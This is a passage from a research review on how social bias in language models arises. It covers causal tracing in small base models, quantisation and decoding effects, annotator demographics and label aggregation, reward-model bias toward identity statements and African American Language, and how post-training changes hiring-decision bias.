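For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the clean preference was 0.241 and the corrupted preference was 0.145. Restoring the group word's state at the first layer raised the preference to about 0.212. The NIE is therefore $(0.212-0.145)/(0.241-0.145)$, or about 0.70, where 0 means that restoring the state had no effect and 1 means a full recovery.

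Across four model families and three types of bias, restoring the model's state at the group word in the first layer recovered 45% to 82% of the lost preference. The other main location was the last layer at the token just before the description. The method makes both results likely. The noise enters only at the group word, so restoring that word's state one layer later removes most of the noise's effect before it can spread. The model also predicts the description from the last-layer state at the token before it.

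The corrupted run also left much of the preference in place. For gender, the noise removed 29% to 46% of it in the four base models. Either some information about the group survived the noise, or the models assigned the stereotyped descriptions a higher probability regardless of the group described. Tracing provides little information about the remaining preference.

The families differed more in which component mediated the effect. The next table gives the NIE for gender when the researchers restored either the group word's whole state at the first layer or only one component's output over the first few layers.

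| Base model | Whole state | MLP only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

In Llama and Pythia, the MLPs accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen, restoring either component was enough to recover the effect, while in OLMo 2 restoring either one alone recovered little of it. A method that removes bias by editing the MLPs of one model might therefore fail on another.

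Studies of GPT-2 disagree about how concentrated the bias is. In the smallest standard version, Vig and colleagues found that changing only 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing all of them. Most of the important heads were in the middle layers, whereas the most important neurons were at the very start of the network. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced bias in a larger version and found that MLPs in the lower layers mattered most. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) instead found candidate features in all 12 layers of GPT-2.

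Part of the disagreement comes from different methods. Researchers may be able to detect a stereotype in a layer even if the model hardly uses that layer's information in its answer. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore measures separately where stereotype information can be detected and where it influences the output.

Even locating a bias precisely would not show that the network's structure caused it, because a model has to store everything it learns somewhere. Researchers developed causal tracing, for example, to locate ordinary facts. Vig and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 with random parameters and found that the structure alone produced almost no bias. Their measure of gender bias in sentences about occupations was 0.12 for this untrained network and 112 for the trained model of the same design.

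Network design could still affect how strongly a model learns a stereotype. To find out, researchers would have to train several designs on the same text in the same order, and repeat each run with different random seeds.

### Model size and distillation

Size is the easiest network feature to compare, because some developers train several sizes of model on the same data. Vig and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on two kinds of sentence. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, changing the pronoun's gender had an effect of 0.25 in the smallest model and 1.05 in the largest. In simpler sentences about one worker, the effects were 112, 116, 97 and 225, in order of increasing model size.

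Larger models were generally more sensitive to gender, though sensitivity did not rise with every increase in size. The measure for the simpler sentences compares "nurse" with "man", so it also rises when a model becomes more certain that "man" goes with "he". Some of the increase may reflect better grammar rather than stronger stereotypes about nurses. The largest GPT-2 has 1.6 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for today's much larger models.

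Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In the two-worker sentences, a distilled GPT-2 showed about half the effect of the smallest standard version (0.12 against 0.25), but in the simpler sentences its effect was slightly larger (131 against 112). Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, cite an earlier study of BERT and RoBERTa in which distillation reduced bias considerably but made the models less capable. A weaker model may score better on a stereotype test because it has learned fewer associations of any kind.

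### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Quantisation compresses a trained model by storing its parameters less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. With 4 bits, each stored number can take only 16 values, so most parameters change slightly.

Marcuzzi and colleagues applied seven quantisation settings to four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with AWQ, a common quantisation method. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the BBQ column covers questions whose text does not contain the answer.

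| Bits per parameter | MMLU accuracy (%) | BBQ bias (0 = none) | RedditBias (50 = no preference) | Toxic outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 3.8 | 73.4 | 88.9 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 5.7 | 73.3 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 7.0 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 52.4 |

After compression, stereotyped answers on BBQ became more common, but bias appeared to fall on RedditBias, which compares the likelihood of paired sentences. The researchers explain the conflict by showing that the compressed models gave lower probabilities to both sentences in a pair. The models had become less certain in general, which moved the RedditBias score closer to 50.

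The BBQ result also needs careful interpretation, because a model's bias score rises if it answers "unknown" less often, even if its lean towards stereotypes is unchanged. At 3 bits, Llama had lost a third of its accuracy on MMLU, so more frequent mistakes could explain much of the increase in bias. Mistakes are a less convincing explanation at 4 bits, where BBQ bias nearly doubled but MMLU accuracy did not fall.

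Llama was the most affected model. With the same method at 3 bits, Qwen2.5 14B's BBQ score stayed at 2.2, and the scores of two reasoning models rose by 1.1 and 1.7 points. Quantisation to 8 bits generally changed little, but all three 8-bit settings raised Llama's score by a statistically significant amount.

The evidence on whether quantisation makes models' decisions less fair is mixed. In one test, models chose between social groups and could decline to answer. Stronger quantisation made them decline less often and favour some groups more. In another, models predicted people's incomes. Before compression, Llama's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 6.1 points. With a quantisation method called GPTQ, this gap fell to 0.2 points at 4 bits but rose to 13.8 at 8 bits, so the results do not show that fewer bits consistently make decisions less fair. The tests used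 only 140 and 200 prompts and ran each model once.

After compression, toxic output fell sharply in most models, but the differences in toxicity between social groups hardly changed. Some of the fall in toxicity came with a loss of quality, as heavily compressed models also gave fewer useful answers and followed instructions less well. A developer who tests only the original model could miss these changes in the compressed version that people use.

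### How decoding turns probabilities into text

A decoding rule can make an imbalance larger or smaller without changing the model. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30% in a sentence about a nurse.

| Decoding rule | "She" (%) | "He" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the likelier word | 100 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84 | 16 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77 | 23 |
| Temperature 1 | 70 | 30 |
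| Temperature 2 | 60 | 40 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the rule squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives $0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2)$, or about 84%, for "she". Greedy decoding, which always picks the likelier word, would make every nurse female even if the model gave "she" a probability of only 51%. An audit that uses greedy decoding therefore cannot distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one.

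Common decoding settings seem to matter less in practice than in the example. Thaler and colleagues generated texts about 220 occupations at temperatures of 1 and 0.7, sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens, and sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reached 90%. The decoding setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share of the texts.

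The study does not show that decoding is harmless. It did not include greedy decoding, which has the largest effect in the example. Women's share also differs so much between occupations that a noticeable shift could explain little of the total variation. If the shares had a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations, a setting used in half the data that lowered every share by 5 points would explain only about 1.5% of the variance. A lower temperature can also raise women's share in some occupations and reduce it in others, and these changes partly cancel out in an average.

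### System prompts and stored user details

The text around a request can also change a model's answer. Many assistants save details from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. Nayeem and Rafiei note that names are among the details chatbots store most often, so a user's name can reach the model even when it is irrelevant to the question.

In the experiment with short user biographies described earlier, models answered factual questions less accurately for users who seemed less educated, so such details can matter. The experiment did not test a memory feature in a working product, where the stored details may be shorter or mixed with other information. The wording of prompts made little difference in Thaler and colleagues' study, but their prompts described workers, not the user. Neither experiment shows how a company's system prompt changes bias in its product.

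## How annotators' judgements enter a model

Annotators decide whether a post is toxic, or which of two answers is better. Developers then train toxicity classifiers and reward models to imitate these decisions. Either kind of model can apply a few hundred people's judgements to millions of texts that those people never read. Word statistics, tokenisers and decoding rules also affect how a model treats social groups, but without anyone judging a particular text.

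### Guidelines, annotators and votes

Annotators label text by following guidelines, which can be prescriptive or descriptive. Prescriptive guidelines give them a rule to apply even if they disagree with it, while under descriptive guidelines they give their own opinion. Suppose a gay man jokingly calls himself a slur in a post. If the rule is that all slurs are hate speech, every annotator has to label the post hate speech. If annotators instead judge for themselves whether the post is offensive, the label depends on who they are.

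*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviews 135 datasets of hate speech and similar abuse in 36 languages. Of these, 23 came with no definition of hate speech, and 78, more than half, came with no information about their annotators' demographics. The rest mostly included age, gender and language, and only six included sexual orientation. Someone who trains a classifier on such data usually cannot find out whether members of the insulted groups helped label it.

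Annotators often disagree, but most datasets give each text a single label. A simple majority settled disagreements in 48 datasets, additional annotators in 27, and meetings in eight. Nine datasets exclude disputed texts, so a classifier trained on one of these has no examples of the cases that people find hardest to label.

A majority vote can erase the view of a group that the other annotators outnumber. Suppose five people label a post about a minority. Four are outsiders, who each see harm with probability 0.2, and one is a member of the minority, who sees harm with probability 0.8. The post gets the label "harmful" if at least three of the five see harm. That happens if three or four outsiders see it (probability 0.0272), or if exactly two outsiders (0.1536) and the insider do. If everyone judges independently, the total probability is

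$$0.0272+0.1536\times 0.8\approx 0.15.$$

Five such insiders would label the post harmful about 94% of the time, and five outsiders about 6% of the time. Replacing one outsider with an insider raises the chance of a harmful label from 6% to only 15%. Conversely, if each outsider sees harm with probability 0.8 and each insider with probability 0.2, a panel of four outsiders and one insider labels the post harmful 85% of the time, although five insiders would do so only 6% of the time.

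### Insiders and outsiders judging the same post

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested which of these directions is more common. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups and had GPT-4o write surrounding comments for many of them, giving 6,822 items in total. Then 828 people in the United States rated how toxic each item would be to the group it mentioned. Three members of that group and three non-members rated each item from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

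Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the items. For posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people, outsiders more often saw harm where insiders saw none. Posts about Asian people were the only ones where outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. For Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. The researchers suggest that Americans have become more sensitive to abuse of certain groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate the harm.

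Group membership does not account for all of the 27.5%, because two panels from the same group would also sometimes disagree. If every person had a 70% chance of calling a post toxic, two panels of three, each deciding by majority, would reach different labels 34% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a group difference, since chance alone would make both directions equally common.

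Suvarna and colleagues tested how much the choice of annotators affects a classifier. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of labels and compared its decisions on 669 new items with the insiders' labels.

| Labels used for training | Agreement with insiders (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3 |
| Outsiders only | 72.3 |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9 |
| Insiders only | 75.2 |

Training on insiders' labels instead of the combined vote gained only two items out of 669, which could easily be chance. This does not show that an ordinary majority vote is harmless, because insiders cast half the votes in this dataset, a much larger share than most minorities would have in an ordinary pool of annotators. Two widely used moderation tools did worse than most of the general-purpose models tested. OpenAI's tool agreed with insiders on 63.6% of items and Google's Perspective API on 58.6%.

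### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

People who don't speak African American Language (AAL) often perceive it as obscene and can see harm where there is none. A classifier trained on their labels repeats the mistake wherever the classifier is used. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019), cited in *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), found racial bias in both toxicity labels and the detectors trained on them. Tweets in AAL were more likely to be labelled "offensive".

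Reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group now use themselves, are a current example. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay people) and the b-word (a slur against women). They collected 100 posts for each slur and gave them to 21 annotators from the targeted groups. The annotators decided twice whether a moderation tool should report a post as hate speech, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

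The insiders disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between −0.06 and 0.25 for these decisions. One annotator took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it made no sense. Recruiting members of the insulted group therefore does not guarantee a single correct label.

For each post, the researchers also compared Perspective API's score for attacking someone's identity with the share of annotators who would report the post. The table shows the average gap, so a smaller number means a closer match.

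| Slur | Annotators assume the author is in the group | Annotators assume the author is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective API scored posts containing the n-word much as the annotators would if a non-Black person had written them. None of these posts scored below 0.40, even when the post paraphrased a song by a Black rapper. The pattern is not clear for the other two slurs. The comparison treats the tool's score as a probability, and only six people judged the posts with the n-word. Chance and colleagues also recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so the annotators do not represent their communities.

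If the right label for a post depends on who wrote it, a classifier that receives only the text lacks the information to label the post reliably. Better annotators alone could not solve that problem.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links annotators' choices between two answers to the scores that a reward model gives. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

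$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give 50%. Developers train the reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the annotators' actual choices. Each choice therefore raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's.

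Suppose 80% of the choices between two answers, A and B, come from a group that prefers A 80% of the time. The other 20% come from a group that prefers A only 30% of the time. A then wins $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.70$ of the comparisons, and the reward model's loss is lowest when A's score is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, above B's. If the developers had asked only the smaller group, B would have scored 0.85 above A. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent the disagreement between the groups, and preference training then pushes the assistant towards A for everyone.

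### Reward models and African American Language

Reward models also have to score requests and answers in dialects that are rare in their training data. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items, each with a request, a better answer and a worse one. They used rules of grammar and pronunciation to translate all three texts into African American Language (AAL), and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher.

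Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points and by as much as 7, and the fall was statistically significant in 12. One item asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. In mainstream English, a model gave the refusal the higher score, but in AAL it gave the higher score to the answer that revealed a PIN. One likely reason is that the preference data, like web collections, contain little AAL.

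The automatic translation may have contributed to the errors. In earlier work, AAL speakers rated the output of the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, but 4.69 for preserving meaning. The researchers also assumed that the better answer remained better after translation.

The models scored the AAL answers lower than the mainstream versions in every case, but this did not hold for texts people had written. Mire and colleagues collected 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, with mainstream versions by human translators. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, nine scored the AAL texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, reward models normally score answers to requests, and these texts were not answers. The evidence for a general penalty on AAL is therefore weaker than the evidence that the models judge translated AAL less accurately.

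Even when the request was in AAL, all 17 models scored an answer in mainstream English above the same answer in AAL. Some AAL speakers might share that preference. In another study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. But a user who wants an assistant to reply in standard English still needs it to recognise the better answer.

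### Statements of identity

A reward model's score can change just because an answer mentions a social group. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data and then had them compare answers that were identical except for the opening sentence, such as "I am a woman." Some of the data came from Reddit, where upvotes determined which of two comments counted as better. The table shows the results for a Llama 2 model trained on votes from a legal advice forum. An unbiased model would score 50% in every row.

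| Opening of the first answer | Opening of the second answer | First answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5 |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4 |
| "I am black." | "I am hispanic." | 81.9 |

These preferences could override the quality of the answers. The model normally matched the Reddit votes about 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when the worse answer began with "I am a woman" and the better one did not.

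The scoring pattern changed with the training data. Models trained on preference data from Anthropic, in which the answers were machine-written, gave the highest scores to answers that did not state an identity. They still tended to score "I am a woman" at least as high as "I am a man", but they generally scored "I am white" above "I am black".

The base models leaned in different directions before training on the Reddit votes but had similar preferences afterwards, which is good evidence that the bias came mainly from the preference data. The study does not explain why the votes had this effect. Few people would begin legal advice by stating their race, so the percentages are also a poor guide to how often the bias would matter in practice.

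Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the influence of identity statements on accuracy by adding copies of the training examples that contained random identity statements but kept the same preferred answer. Training with statements about gender also reduced the influence of statements about race, and the models lost little of their general accuracy.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

Reward models also score answers to questions on which people legitimately disagree. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from US opinion surveys and recorded the score for each possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The measure of similarity was

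$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{D(q)}{D_{\max}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D(q)$ is the distance between the model's percentages and the group's on question $q$, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance. A perfect match gives 1.

Overall similarity to respondents depended mostly on the model, and on a second dataset it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of the groups, from most to least similar, was alike across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

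This does not prove that annotators from those groups shaped the models. If a model gives every answer nearly the same score, its percentages will be close to those of whichever group is most evenly divided, even if the model has learned nothing about that group's opinions.

Elle also ran the reward models on BBQ and StereoSet. Some often gave the stereotyped answer the highest score, while others favoured "unknown" or showed no clear preference. All of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about certain other groups. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt hardly brought the scores closer to that group's opinions. Most of the data date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

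### How well group membership predicts a label

Developers cannot rely on recruiting the right mix of annotators to correct these biases, because demographics are a weak guide to how an individual will label a text. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators and found that group membership can have a substantial effect on toxicity labels, but does not consistently explain differences in less charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. In one study, people's moral values influenced their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did.

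Annotators can also disagree for reasons unrelated to identity. A text may be ambiguous, the guideline may be unclear, or an annotator may be tired or careless. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. A developer who treats every label chosen by a minority of annotators as the perspective of a minority group will keep many mistakes in the data.

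A group difference that barely helps to predict individual labels can still have a large effect on majority votes, though. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another consider a post harmful. Knowing someone's group does not help to guess their label, because "harmful" is at least as good a guess as "harmless" for both groups. Yet a panel of 101 people from the first group would label the post harmful by majority vote about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a panel from the second group.

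In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that earlier studies found weak effects because they included too few annotator attributes. Zhang and Çöltekin combined education, politics, age, gender, race and other attributes to predict each annotator's labels. On hate speech, their best model reached an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a text-only model trained on majority labels. F1 combines the share of annotators' hate labels that a model finds with the share of its predicted hate labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

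Most of this advantage disappeared when they changed the component that converts text into numbers. The scores were 0.708 and 0.698 with BERT, and 0.710 and 0.702 with RoBERTa. These gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The gains on a second dataset, about toxicity, were more consistent, at 0.03 to 0.04 with both BERT and RoBERTa.

Nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test had also labelled texts in the training data. A long list of attributes can almost identify a person, so the model may have learned individuals' habits instead of patterns that their groups share. A 2025 study that Xu and Jurgens cite supports this possibility, since models trained with demographic details seemed to rely more on signals specific to each annotator.

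### Keeping every label and modelling combined identities

Keeping all the labels preserves information that is lost in a vote. In the five-person panel example, the dataset would show that one person saw harm and that this person was the only insider. The developer could then predict how different people would label a new post. Jury learning, a method from 2022, lets a developer choose the make-up of an imagined jury and predicts its members' votes. The developer still has to decide whose judgement counts, but the method makes that decision explicit.

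Small groups of annotators remain a problem, and combining attributes makes them even smaller, as it does in training text. In Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech test, non-binary annotators supplied 64 labels, while men and women supplied more than 10,000. Estimates for such small groups are unreliable, but merging them into larger groups hides any differences.

A multilevel model is a compromise between these options. It first predicts an intersectional group's labels from the separate effects of its attributes, and then adds an adjustment for the combination. If the group has few annotators, the model keeps the adjustment small. In simplified form, the adjustment for group $g$ is

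$$\hat u_g=\frac{n_g}{n_g+k}\,d_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of annotators in the group and $d_g$ is the observed difference from the prediction. The constant $k$ is larger when individuals within a group vary a lot compared with the differences between groups.

Suppose disabled Black women label posts as harmful 20 percentage points more often than their separate attributes predict, and $k$ is 20. The model adjusts its prediction by 4 points with 5 such annotators and by about 17 points with 100. This limits the effect of a few people's labels, but it can also understate a real difference until the developers recruit more annotators.

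Xu and Jurgens found that the most successful methods share information between annotators while still allowing them to differ. These methods handle sparse labels better and can make predictions for new annotators, but these results do not show that the finished classifier treats people more fairly. Most fairness tests in this field only report gaps between groups, without defining a fair outcome.

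There is little direct evidence on how combined identities affect labels. Suvarna and colleagues compared members and non-members of one group at a time, so they could not tell whether Black women judge posts differently than their race and gender would separately predict. In the study of slurs, annotators who belonged to several of the groups each chose one word to label. At least one annotator was uncomfortable labelling posts that also insulted groups they did not belong to.

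The available labels can also hide combinations of bias. In 24 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, annotators had to choose between mutually exclusive categories. An annotator may then have to label an insult against Black women as either racist or sexist. More diverse annotators cannot fix this unless the designers also change the labels.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label text, partly because doing so is cheap and spares people from reading abuse. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels favour particular groups. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. The researchers compared the models' 75,223 labels with those of human annotators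 whose gender, race or education they knew.

The models did not consistently agree more with any one group. They agreed more often with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreement with each group were all between 0.46 and 0.55. The level of disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

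Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. Their results support this only for average agreement between broad groups. They combined all non-white annotators, so opposite differences for Black and Asian annotators could have cancelled out. They also did not separately analyse texts about an annotator's own group, although the differences in *ModelCitizens* concerned such texts. The study did not test combined identities either.

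A model used as an annotator usually gives a text one label, so it does not restore the variety of opinions that a majority vote removes. Developers can prompt it to answer as several imagined people, but Xu and Jurgens report that such personas explain only a small part of the variation in real labels. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the labels may reflect stereotypes of a group instead of its members' opinions.

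## What post-training does to bias learned in pre-training

Annotators and reward models influence an assistant only during post-training, after the base model has learned stereotypes from its training text. The direct evidence on whether post-training reduces these stereotypes is mixed, as Gadhia and colleagues note, although many people assume that it does. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training left models' preferences for stereotyped sentences almost unchanged. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that it made the effects of race, gender and disability on hiring decisions several times larger. Both studies compared base models with instruct versions of the same models, so the conflict does not come from comparing unrelated model families.

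### Stereotyped sentences before and after post-training

Yahia and colleagues measured how much more probability three small models assigned to the stereotyped sentences in StereoSet than to the anti-stereotyped ones. The table shows how much this gap changed between the base model and the instruct model.

| Model | Gender | Race | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
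| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Only three of the nine changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three strengthened the stereotyped preference: gender and occupation in OLMo 2, and occupation in Qwen. Gender stereotypes were the strongest and racial stereotypes the weakest in every model, before and after post-training.

The team then tested whether post-training had changed how the models represent social groups internally. They used cross-model patching, which adds noise to the group word, as in ordinary causal tracing, but restores a state saved from the other version of the model. For example, they ran the base model on a sentence about Italy, saved its state at the word "Italy", and inserted that state into the instruct model, which had received the sentence with noise added to that word. If post-training had rewritten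 what the model stores about Italians, the base model's state should not work in the instruct model.

The base model's internal state restored the instruct model's bias about as well as the instruct model's own state did. For gender stereotypes, adding noise reduced the OLMo 2 instruct model's preference from 0.261 to 0.161. Restoring the model's own first-layer state at the group word recovered about 69% of the lost preference, and inserting the base model's state recovered about 70%. The researchers repeated the test in both directions between base and instruct models, for three model families and three types of stereotype. At that location, recovery from the two sources never differed by more than 0.024 on a scale where 1 is full recovery, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

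This result is less surprising given how little post-training changed the models' parameters. Yahia and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between corresponding blocks of parameters, which is 1 if two blocks point in exactly the same direction. The median was 0.987 for Llama, 0.995 for OLMo 2 and 0.9999 for Qwen. With parameters so similar, a state from one version should usually work in the other. But the same small changes turned text predictors into assistants that answer questions, so they can have large effects on behaviour. The experiment shows that the stereotypes from pre-training are still present and usable after post-training, but not that an assistant will use them in the same way when asked for a decision.

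The patching experiments used only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, although the sentence tests covered OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion.

### Hiring decisions in 177 occupations

Wang and colleagues tested 20 instruct models and nine base models, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The instruct models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment and used public labour data to set realistic requirements for each.

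They generated 100 candidates per occupation, with randomly drawn education, work experience, grades and skills, and used GPT-4o to help turn these into CVs. They then made eight versions of every CV, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. A block of text near the top stated all three attributes, so the models did not have to guess them from a name. Each model chose one candidate from each of 400 pairs of CVs per occupation, making 70,800 decisions in total.

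The two candidates in a pair always had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of qualifications from those of group labels:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\sum_g b_g\,(g_1-g_2)+\sum_k w_k\,(x_{k1}-x_{k2})+c\,(o_1-o_2).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the model picks the first and second candidates, respectively. For each group $g$, $g_1$ is 1 if the first candidate belongs to it and 0 if not, and $g_2$ is defined the same way for the second. The $x_k$ are the candidates' qualifications, with weights $w_k$, and the last term accounts for the order of the two CVs. The coefficient $b_g$ is the log discrimination ratio for the group.

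Across the instruct models, this ratio was +0.119 for women, +0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. A model choosing between two otherwise identical candidates would therefore pick the woman over the man about 53.0% of the time, the Black candidate over the White one 52.0% of the time, and the disabled candidate over the non-disabled one 48.3% of the time. All 20 instruct models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Some models also favoured disabled candidates, but the average effect was a statistically significant penalty.

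In the base models, the ratios had the same signs but were much smaller, at +0.026, +0.019 and −0.035. The researchers compared ten instruct models with their own base versions and report that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

### Large percentages from a small base

These percentages are large partly because the starting values are close to zero. In the ten pairs, the chance that a model would pick a woman over an otherwise identical man rose from 50.6% to 53.2%. The chance that it would pick a disabled candidate over an otherwise identical non-disabled one fell from 49.1% to 47.8%.

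The base models barely responded to qualifications either. The regression explained essentially none of their choices, so they were answering almost at random. The researchers left out one base model, Qwen2.5 3B, because it rarely gave valid answers. The next table shows how the weights changed in the ten pairs. All values are in units of the log discrimination ratio, and an increase of 100% means a weight doubled in size.

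| What differs between the candidates | Base models | Instruct models | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female rather than male | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black rather than White | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% |
| General skills, one standard deviation higher | +0.074 | +0.304 | 310% |
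| Grades, one standard deviation higher | +0.142 | +0.496 | 249% |
| Has the required technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 | 235% |

All these weights would increase together if the model answered less randomly. Suppose a model that normally picks the woman in 53.2% of otherwise equal pairs instead ignores the CVs three times out of four and guesses at random. It would then pick the woman only 50.8% of the time, and the log discrimination ratio would fall from 0.126 to about 0.03, close to what the researchers measured in base models. Post-training could therefore increase the measured effect of gender by teaching the model to do the task, without making it more favourable to women.

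If this were the whole explanation, every weight would have grown by the same factor. The advantages of women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, somewhat more than the weights on qualifications, which grew by factors of 3.4 to 4.5. But the starting values are uncertain. Given the standard error of the base models' estimate for women, their advantage could have grown anywhere from about fourfold to sevenfold. So the evidence that post-training specifically favoured women and Black candidates is weaker than it first appears.

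The disability penalty grew by a factor of 2.5, less than the weight on any qualification did. A disabled candidate would have needed about 1.6 more years of education to offset the penalty in the base models, and 0.9 more in the instruct models. The disability label therefore came to matter less relative to qualifications, although Wang and colleagues ask why post-training singles out disability. Disabled candidates still ended up worse off in absolute terms, and the absolute chance of selection determines who gets an interview.

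The matched pairs also cannot show which part of post-training caused the changes. Wang and colleagues attribute them to alignment, by which they mean everything that separates the instruct model from the base model, including both instruction-following and safety training.

### When credentials count for more

Wang and colleagues also examined whether the same qualification helped some candidates more than others. In the instruct models, good general skills helped women, Black people and disabled people more than other candidates, and the extra benefit was slightly larger for disabled candidates. Each additional year of work experience counted for more if the candidate was female or Black, but for slightly less if the candidate was disabled.

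For a candidate with average qualifications, the researchers found that post-training raised the combined rewards for qualifications by 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates, in the same units as before. But it introduced an extra penalty of between 0.054 and 0.072 for candidates from all three groups who had no work experience. Their CVs had no section on past jobs, which also left out their general skills. Economists have found a similar pattern in people, who tend to assume the worst about members of marginalised groups when information is missing but reward them generously for proven ability.

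The effects also varied by occupation, and women's advantage was larger in better-paid jobs. The penalty for disabled candidates ranged from about 0.04 in the occupations where disabled workers are rarest to about 0.10 in those where they are most common. The models were therefore not simply copying the make-up of the workforce, which would have produced a smaller penalty where disabled workers are common.

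### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues took their human benchmark from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. The table shows log discrimination ratios for the employers and the average instruct model. The model averages differ slightly from those above because Wang and colleagues combined the models differently.

| Group | Human employers | Instruct models |
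|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.040 | +0.123 |
| Black people | −0.379 | +0.088 |
| Disabled people | −0.530 | −0.060 |
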